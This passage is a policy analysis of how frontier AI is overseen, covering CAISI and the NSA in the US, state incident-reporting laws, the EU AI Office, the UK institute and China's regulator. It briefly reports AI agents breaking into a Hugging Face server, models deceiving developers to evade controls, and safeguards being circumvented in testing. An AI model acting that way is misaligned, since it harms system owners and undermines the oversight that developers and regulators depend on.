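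All three episodes involve one administration, and two involve a single company it had publicly attacked. Another president might have used the same laws more carefully, or not used them against an American developer at all. The Pentagon was also choosing a supplier, and courts give the government more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. Anthropic could still sell Claude to everyone else, which it could not do under a shutdown order. An AI statute with clear triggers and deadlines might restrain officials better than these laws, which were written for other purposes. But section 3252 already required a written justification, consultation and a report to Congress on milder measures, and the Pentagon treated these requirements mostly as formalities.

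## Who tests frontier models for the US government

CAISI, a team in the Commerce Department, is the government's main civilian evaluator of frontier AI. It appears to have tested Fable 5 days before the department took the model offline in June 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's findings seem to have had little influence on what happened next. The NSA, its main rival, knows more about cyberattacks and since June has had the leading role in deciding which models need special review. CAISI has the broader record of testing but runs on about $15 million a year. The NSA's record is much harder to judge because almost everything about its testing is secret.

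### CAISI's agreements and staff

CAISI cannot make a company hand over a model, so it relies on agreements with developers. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

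Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards weakened or removed. The public version may refuse to write malware, so testing it mostly measures how well it refuses. Testing the unguarded version shows what an attacker could get by getting around the refusals. Officials who learned of a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards needed this information to judge how serious it was.

CAISI also has some access to classified information. Its agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The government therefore does not have to move testing into an intelligence agency just to use classified information.

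CAISI is small, but Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. But neither companies nor anyone in government has to act on CAISI's findings.

The number of evaluations does not show how good the work is. The safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. The documents are weak evidence that CAISI missed them, because much of its work concerns national security and it may have reported its findings privately.

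### Three directors in four months

Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, was CAISI's director for four days in April 2026. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that a Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times, says the White House asked him to resign. Some officials blamed the White House's feud with Anthropic.

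His replacement, Chris Fall, had worked at the Energy Department. Curi reported that Fall resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering who runs NIST, took over as acting director and was still doing both jobs in November.

The intelligence agencies have not been much more stable. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in April 2025 President Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, who had led the NSA for just over a year, and that Haugh's civilian deputy also lost her job. On June 2, 2026, Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting Director of National Intelligence. OPB's *Trump appoints housing official as acting director of national intelligence* (2026) notes that Pulte's official biography listed no intelligence experience. By October, Jay Clayton,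 a former SEC chairman, held the post.

Moving CAISI's work to the intelligence agencies would therefore not protect it from sudden changes in leadership. But the NSA has a large career staff that can keep working through a change of director, while CAISI is small enough that losing a few people could stop a project.

### Why the published budgets differ

News reports put CAISI's budget at either $10 million or $15 million, and both figures are right. Congress provided $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. CAISI also received a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The $15 million figure includes half of that loan.

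The comparisons with the UK can also be reconciled if they use different figures for CAISI's funding. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer says the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, which implies a little under $90 million if it starts from $15 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

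The $15 million budget does not go far, largely because technical staff are expensive. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee typically costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the whole budget would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing or contractors.

| Annual amount | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's 2026 funding |
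| $15 million | The same funding plus half of the two-year loan |
| $20 million | The most a pending House bill could authorise |
| $26 million | Basic tests and standards, as estimated by Institute for Progress |
| $27 million | The administration's request for 2027 |
| $84 million | Everything the administration's AI plan asks of CAISI, as estimated by Institute for Progress |
| $100 million | The level in the draft Great American AI Act |

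*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a paper from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a larger version of CAISI that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set up. The setup cost is high partly because the centre would have its own secure computing facilities.

The Institute for Progress also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the British institute's share of total government spending. That is a poor target, because testing a model does not cost more in a country with a bigger government. The $84 million estimate is more useful because it is based on the number of people needed for each task.

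Congress has shown interest in giving CAISI more money. FedScoop reported that Obernolte offered an amendment to give CAISI $100 million, then withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported it. Transformer reported another obstacle, a House rule that limited the bill to $20 million. The bill would also establish CAISI in law and commission a study of moving it out of NIST.

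### What the NSA can test

The NSA has learned a great deal about how real attacks work from its own hacking and defense. For example, if it knew of an unpublished flaw in a common router, it could test whether a new model finds the flaw unaided. An evaluator without such knowledge would have to use public flaws, which might have been in the model's training data.

In May 2026, several people familiar with the work said the NSA had been testing Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from full public release because of its hacking abilities, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). They did not describe the tests or results. This is evidence that the NSA gets early access, but it does not show whether the agency evaluates models better than CAISI.

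The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk two months earlier. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said the legal fight had not set the intelligence agencies back in the near term but could become a "massive liability" if it dragged on. CAISI shares the weakness of depending on voluntary access, but Commerce was not trying to force a contract term on Anthropic when it negotiated testing.

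CISA, the agency that would regulate frontier AI under the Kill Switch Act, was further behind. The Institute for Progress notes that CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after the model's release. Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, could probably borrow the NSA's experts, but it was not ahead of CAISI in understanding the models.

### Risks outside both agencies' expertise

Both evaluators focus most on cybersecurity. CAISI also studies whether models could help hostile groups develop chemical or biological weapons. But expertise on those weapons is spread across the government, and the Institute for Progress expects CAISI to need partners such as Homeland Security and the Energy Department to build the tests. The NSA is a less obvious place for this work because, as Uren (2026) points out in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, it does not specialize in biology or chemistry. Uren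 adds that no single agency has all the expertise needed to review models.

Neither agency is well placed to judge effects on jobs, privacy or discrimination, which mostly appear after release. Measuring them requires data from employers, hospitals and users that neither agency now collects. CAISI's mandate has moved away from such questions since June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary told it to focus more on national security and foreign AI.

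Even the security tests have gaps. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older tests check only the result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent could make a serious mistake along the way and still pass, so evaluators have to examine every step. This takes much more labour than marking answers, which is another reason CAISI's small staff matters.

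### The dispute of May 2026

Politico reported on May 5 that the Trump administration was considering whether to vet models before release, but within days the White House had distanced itself from tighter rules. According to Uren, Sean Cairncross, the president's National Cyber Director, proposed an evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials objected because CAISI was already doing much of this work.

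CAISI announced its three new agreements on May 5, during this argument. By May 8 the announcement was gone from its website. Hindustan Times reports that White House officials ordered its removal while they finished an executive order. *The Washington Post* quoted a source who called the conflict between Commerce and the president's security aides a "knife fight".

Cairncross had a reasonable case, because intelligence agencies have deep cyber expertise and a centre among them could easily compare a model's abilities with what foreign hackers were trying to do. But the centre would have had to rebuild CAISI's relationships with developers, which went back to 2024, and it might have done less testing of anything outside national security.

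Several people in the debate wanted both agencies involved. Himes called it "insane" to deny the NSA early access to the best hacking tools, but also wanted a role for Commerce. Uren thought the intelligence agencies should contribute their expertise without controlling the whole process. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the president, warned that overzealous testing could slow new products whichever agency ran it.

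### What Executive Order 14409 does

The order Trump signed on June 2 put security officials in charge of the most important decisions but did not create Cairncross's centre. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models.

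The order calls a model that passes a certain threshold a "covered frontier model". Read literally, it has the NSA's director set that threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and the Pentagon. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) interprets the order as also having the director decide whether each model passes. A director with both powers could change the threshold and then apply it, with no public record of either step.

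The Commerce Department has only a consulting role in designing the process, through the head of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI. Congress rejected a similar arrangement for the security of civilian government computers in 1987.

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a few banks and hospitals on March 31, 2027. Under the voluntary framework:

1. The developer asks the government whether the model is likely to be covered.
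2. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, starting on March 1.
3. The developer and the government choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, so that they can use it to find and fix their own weaknesses.
4. The developer releases the model more widely whenever it chooses.

Under the order, the government could get a model up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners, though many accounts describe the 30 days as a review before public release. That could be well before the public sees the model. But the developer can skip every step without penalty, and because 30 days is a maximum, it could also hand over the model only a week before the release to partners.

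The benchmark covers only cyber abilities. A model that could not hack anything but could help a novice grow a pathogen would fall outside the definition. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements, if the developer allowed it.

### How far the order rules out licensing

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Officials can still use other laws, because another clause leaves existing agency powers untouched. Ten days after the president signed the order, Commerce used one of those powers against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue the government for ignoring the limit on licensing.

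Informal pressure can come close to licensing anyway. Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI agreed because it saw this as the way to a public launch, which took place on July 9. By then, companies were unsure which agency was in charge, because the White House had made the request to OpenAI and Commerce had issued the order to Anthropic.

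The government might have had good reasons to be cautious about a model it considered as capable as Mythos. But it gave OpenAI neither a standard to meet nor a way to appeal a refusal, both of which a licensing law would normally provide.

### The halt to CAISI's publications

A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the order. CAISI could keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over model evaluation. The White House replied that many agencies were working closely together and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

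A short pause in CAISI's publishing was defensible, because the NSA was designing a secret benchmark and a public CAISI report might have revealed something about it. Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But that reason is much weaker now. The 60-day deadline passed on August 1, and the White House finished its framework that month. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research.

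Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the halt in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and supported a role for it. He wanted CAISI to work alongside the NSA and publish its own research "to the extent possible".

Budd's best example was CAISI's work on DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. CAISI published a report on serious security weaknesses in those models, which helped American businesses avoid them. A secret report might have protected government computers, but a small firm choosing a model would not have seen it. Publishing the report also let outside researchers build on CAISI's methods and challenge its mistakes.

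The two agencies could divide the work as Budd suggested. CAISI could publish a model's overall performance and the weaknesses users need to know about, while the NSA kept its test attacks secret. They would still disagree about some findings. If the NSA could block any publication by calling it sensitive, CAISI would have independent control only over harmless results. That problem would be smaller if the NSA had a deadline to object and someone outside both agencies then made the decision.

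### A testing framework that the public cannot read

On August 4 the White House showed a draft of its framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but it did not plan to publish the text. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called that decision "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret in September.

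Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that smaller companies also did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. A small developer could ask the government about its own model but could not easily tell whether officials had treated a larger rival the same way.

A security company chosen as a partner, with early access to a powerful model, could spend weeks building products before its competitors had seen the model. Officials could therefore use the list of partners to reward friends, and Hickok warns that the order lets the administration pick winners and losers.

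The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, but its case for withholding nearly everything else is weak. It could publish the timetable, the confidentiality rules, the criteria for choosing partners and the number of models reviewed without helping hackers. The order requires no unclassified report to Congress, so even most lawmakers may have trouble finding out whether the process works.

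The White House has also tried to ensure that the US government tests new models first. Cairncross's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British institute until American officials had examined them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, but the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. If American tests remain secret and British ones come later, customers will have less outside evidence about a model when it is released.

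### The September accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, relies mainly on the companies to check themselves. The one-page text describes four layers, according to Crowell & Moring:

- The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for unintended access to computer systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
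- An outside auditor examines the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. The heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The accord has no legal force, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

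Several people checking the same controls may catch mistakes that one would miss. But the company hires the auditor, as it would hire a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, and under the accord it can also restrict what the auditor sees. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing would have if the largest companies were setting up their own evaluation systems. The accord does not define that role. CAISI could use its experience to check the auditors' methods, but only if the companies let it see the evidence.

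### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports directly to him and his chief of staff. Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Trump did not say what authority it would have, and nothing he released gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

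RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported that the task force adopted a charter at its first meeting and asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and the control and accountability of models. These areas go well beyond the June order, which dealt only with cyber abilities. They do not include jobs or discrimination, even though the task force is supposed to consult consumers and public interest groups.

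The task force has 120 days to recommend what the government should do, so its report is due around February 1, 2027, counting from the announcement. Scott Kupor, the group's vice chair, said in October that the government would not just wait for companies to report that they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check compliance and pursue enforcement.

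A month later the administration had still not explained how it would monitor the companies. On December 3 it agreed some dates with them, as CNA (2026) reported:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

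The dates make it easier to check whether companies follow the accord, for example whether each has an auditor by New Year. But the auditors may start before the minimum standards exist, and the companies would still set most of the test they have to pass. None of the reported milestones requires a company to give CAISI or the NSA access to a model.

### CAISI's move towards the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November, CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials asked for anonymity to protect current staff. CAISI formally remained part of the Commerce Department, so there may be no order or regulation recording the change, which makes it hard for Congress to examine.

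Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank that focuses on democracy and civil liberties, argues that choosing Clayton and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to help lead the task force shows that the administration wants the executive to make decisions about model safety in secret. Under this approach, Toh says, the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights get less attention, and nobody explains decisions of great public importance.

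The secret framework and the halt to CAISI's reports support Toh's point about secrecy. The task force's membership is weaker evidence, because it also includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and Clayton spent years in financial regulation before moving to intelligence. Clayton has cited the way financial regulators developed risk models with banks as an example for AI.

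Others argue that working closely with the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. The claim about influence has some support. According to Transformer, CAISI apparently had its own test results on Fable 5 in June, while the president's aides, cabinet members and business leaders fought over what to do. If CAISI's experts had taken part in those discussions, the government might have chosen a narrower restriction.

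But a closer relationship could also give the White House more influence over CAISI. The White House removed one CAISI director and told the agency to stop publishing while CAISI still reported only to Commerce. Closer ties would make such instructions easier to give and harder to notice. Public reports would be a useful safeguard, since officials would find it harder to misrepresent a result that anyone could read.

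The administration requested $27 million for CAISI for 2027 before the latest models appeared, and it could move more money from other parts of NIST without waiting for Congress. Its 2028 request will show whether CAISI's new position has brought it anything close to the $84 million its assigned work would cost.

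## Choices made by US states, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

California, New York and Illinois each divide oversight of frontier AI between a state agency and an elected attorney general. The European Union has given nearly all oversight powers to an office inside its executive. The United Kingdom relies on a testing institute with no legal powers, and China uses an internet regulator that is part of the Communist Party's structure. None of these governments has created an independent commission for frontier AI.

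### The three state laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sends the reports to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Illinois chose its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which will administer the law in consultation with the attorney general (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers there must report to both (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026).

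| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours, starting from a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours |
| Agency's power to write rules | Only to accept equivalent federal reporting standards | Rules to implement the law, possibly including extra reporting duties | Guidance |
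| Penalties | Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation | Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million; the office can fine unregistered developers $1,000 a day | Civil penalties; no private lawsuits |

Illinois comes closest to what the Kill Switch Act would do nationally, but the Illinois agency has no border or immigration officers. It mostly prepares for floods and tornadoes, and also runs the state's nuclear safety programmes.

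The California and New York laws don't give the agencies power to issue subpoenas, test models or stop them. BillTrack50's summary of the Illinois law lists no such powers either. Illinois will get evidence from independent auditors as well as developers, because large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developers must send redacted audit reports to the agency and the attorney general, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California's main alternative source is company staff, whom the law protects if they report a serious danger to the attorney general.

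California also lets only the legislature, not the regulator, change the definitions of terms such as "frontier model". Its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them. New York also set its threshold of 10^26 operations in the statute.

Voters in California, New York and Illinois elect the attorney general separately from the governor, which gives these states one form of independence that Congress can no longer easily provide. A governor who disliked a lawsuit against an AI company could not dismiss the attorney general who brought it. But elected attorneys general have political ambitions and may prefer to sue unpopular companies. They also need information, and in California and New York the reports go first to an agency under the governor. New York's office only has to "consider" passing them on. A governor who wanted to protect a developer could try to keep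 a damaging report within the agency. Illinois avoids this problem by sending reports directly to the attorney general.

### How New York moved the reports to its financial regulator

New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Assembly member Alex Bores introduced in March 2025, sent incident reports only to the attorney general. The version that both chambers passed in June, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), added the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services as a recipient. It also banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, let the attorney general seek an injunction, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

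Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the whole bill with a nearly verbatim copy of California's law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). In negotiations, legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and secured a new office in the Department of Financial Services with broader authority than California's agency. The final text does not mention the homeland security division.

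The official explanations only partly explain the choice of agency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", which is a reason to rewrite the duties but not to choose a different agency. The New York Governor's Office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* includes a statement from Kaitlin Asrow, the financial regulator's acting head, citing the agency's experience in writing rules for banks' use of AI. Funding may also have mattered, because the regulator already charges financial companies for the cost of supervising them, and the new law makes large AI developers pay for their own oversight in the same way.

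None of these explanations includes criticism of the homeland security division, so the move is weak evidence against using a security agency. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that the division is still helping to implement the law.

In the same deal, New York dropped two more important provisions from the final law, a ban on unreasonably risky releases and an express power to seek an injunction. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* had objected that the ban would give the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. That concern was fair, but without the ban the law gives New York no clear way to keep a dangerous model off the market.

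### Whether the state laws would catch a rogue agent

The definition of an incident also became narrower. Under the June 2025 version, a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" counted as a safety incident if the behavior showed an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified.

Under California's law and the final New York law, most kinds of incident must involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, so the test might not qualify as that kind of evaluation. But the company could argue that its agents exploited flaws in a server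 without deceiving anyone.

If the break-in did qualify, the reporting deadline would depend on the state. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on July 20, 2026, so the report would have been due by August 4 under California's 15-day limit and by July 23 under New York's 72-hour limit.

### What the states have built so far

California's law has been in force for nearly a year, but the public knows little about how it works in practice. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first annual summary, with anonymised information, is due on January 1, 2027.

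New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is just starting. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment in September. The new deputy director, Marc Gilman, was previously the top lawyer at a compliance technology company. The state has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. That is slightly more than Congress gave CAISI for 2026, even though DIGIT will mostly read reports while CAISI tests models.

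New York has placed the technical work in a new centre at Binghamton University. The centre, which has $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. On November 17 the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) adds that the unit will also investigate potential harms and help develop policy. New York is therefore spreading several disciplines across separate bodies instead of hiring them all into one regulator. This should be quicker, but the university's researchers will depend on access that the law does not guarantee them.

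Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul is also considering requiring kill switches that could isolate or shut down an advanced model that was out of control.

### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models across the European Union. It is part of the digital policy department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as hiring software, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

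Developers have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2, 2026, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains. Its powers are now much stronger than those of any American state agency. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists them:

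- It can demand information and documents.
- It can get access to a model in order to evaluate it.
- It can require a developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk.
- In serious cases, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million, while the most New York could recover for a repeat violation is $3 million. Refusing to provide information can bring a fine by itself, The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes. The office can also commission outside experts to evaluate a model, with access to its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

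Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can "request" that a developer withdraw a model, and can fine a developer that ignores the request. The Act also applies the EU's general rules on product supervision to these models. Under those rules, a developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, but the Commission can skip this step in urgent cases. The EU's Court of Justice can review the Commission's decisions.

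The European Commission also has broader power than regulators in the US states to define which models face stricter duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk" and imposes those duties on it. The Commission can change the threshold, but the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold as a systemic risk. This seems a better balance than the two extremes in the American bills, since the regulator can act first and elected politicians can still stop it.

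The EU's AI Office employs technologists, lawyers, economists and policy specialists. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* highlights the work of Professor Abate, an engineer and computer scientist who studies how to verify and control AI systems. A scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts, who must be independent of AI developers, can send the office a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a serious risk. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, but the alert makes it harder for officials to say later that they were not warned.

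### Whether the AI Office is independent enough

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed a more independent body for the EU, an AI Office with its own legal personality outside the Commission. The final AI Act gave the powers to the Commission instead.

Critics of that choice worry that the Commission has other goals, since it also promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. Its competition work gives some reason for concern. In September 2025 Reuters reported that the Commission had held back a fine on Google's advertising business after its trade commissioner objected during tariff talks with Washington. The Commission fined the company €2.95 billion a few days later, so trade policy delayed the penalty but did not prevent it.

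The Commission is still better protected from political control than an American cabinet department. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and no national leader can dismiss them at will. A French president could not order the AI Office to treat the French developer Mistral leniently, although France could lobby for it. The office is much less protected from the Commission's own leaders, who control its staff and budget.

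The office has had its powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge how well it uses them. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the office's preferred tool, and expects to continue or intensify them now that the office can also impose fines. Talking to engineers is a sensible way to fix many problems quickly, but outsiders see little of these discussions and may struggle to tell whether the office has persuaded a developer to change or has simply accepted its explanation.

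The EU's code of practice gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Setting deadlines according to the harm is more sensible than allowing 15 days for almost all incidents, as California does. The code is voluntary, and although Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others have signed it, a company that has not can try to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act in another way.

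### The United Kingdom's institute without powers

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of its science and technology department. The institute is one of the best-known government bodies that test frontier AI, but no law requires anyone to cooperate with it. It cannot demand documents, decide which models the law covers, write binding rules or stop a release.

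In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute still has experts in several fields, including machine learning, biology and cybersecurity. The 2025 change narrowed its mandate but did not move it into a security agency. The US Commerce Department narrowed CAISI's mandate in a similar way four months later.

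The institute has published more evidence of its work than the other bodies in this comparison. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. The institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but some safeguards had become much harder to beat. Its experts took about ten minutes to find a general method of getting one model to help with biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Such results help companies fix weaknesses and show the public whether safeguards are improving.

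Access is voluntary, so each company decides what the institute can examine. In 2026 the institute tested GPT-6 Astra but did not receive Mythos 5.1, although it had the same expertise in both cases.

Other British regulators do have compulsory powers. The Information Commissioner's Office can demand information about the use of personal data, and Ofcom can demand information about online safety. Neither could use these powers to examine an unreleased model simply because it might help someone build a weapon.

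### Why Britain still has no AI bill

In November 2024 Kyle said the government planned a bill to make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with some independence from ministers. No such bill followed. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI law.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham believes international principles on AI should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On November 30 his office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

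A good argument for this order is that most frontier developers train their models abroad, so a company that disliked British rules could release its models in Britain later or not at all. Shared rules would make that less attractive. But an agreement could take years, and its principles would not give the institute access to anything unless Parliament also passed a law. Britain could start with a short bill that made testing agreements binding, then revise it once other countries had agreed on common rules. The law would also give Britain a concrete example to show the governments it was trying to persuade.

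### China's internet regulator

The Cyberspace Administration of China has strong powers over AI services and almost no independence from the country's leaders. It is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body that President Xi Jinping chairs. Zhuang Rongwen, who became its director in 2018, was also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department. The agency's work reflects this background, as it regulated online speech long before it regulated AI.

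Its main AI rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023). A company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion or mobilise people must first carry out a security assessment and file details with the authorities. A technical standard from 2024 describes how to test such a service:

1. The company prepares questions that cover 31 risks, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination and violations of privacy.
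2. It puts at least 300 questions that the model should refuse to the model, which must refuse at least 95% of them.
3. It does the same with at least 300 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

With exactly 300 questions in each test, a model could answer up to 15 forbidden questions and refuse up to 15 permitted ones and still pass. The limit on refusals would be useful to any regulator, because it stops companies from passing a safety test with a model that refuses nearly everything.

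The Cyberspace Administration can also inspect a service and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. If a company refuses to correct a violation, the authorities can suspend the service. A company is unlikely to overturn a decision in court, since Chinese courts answer to the party too.

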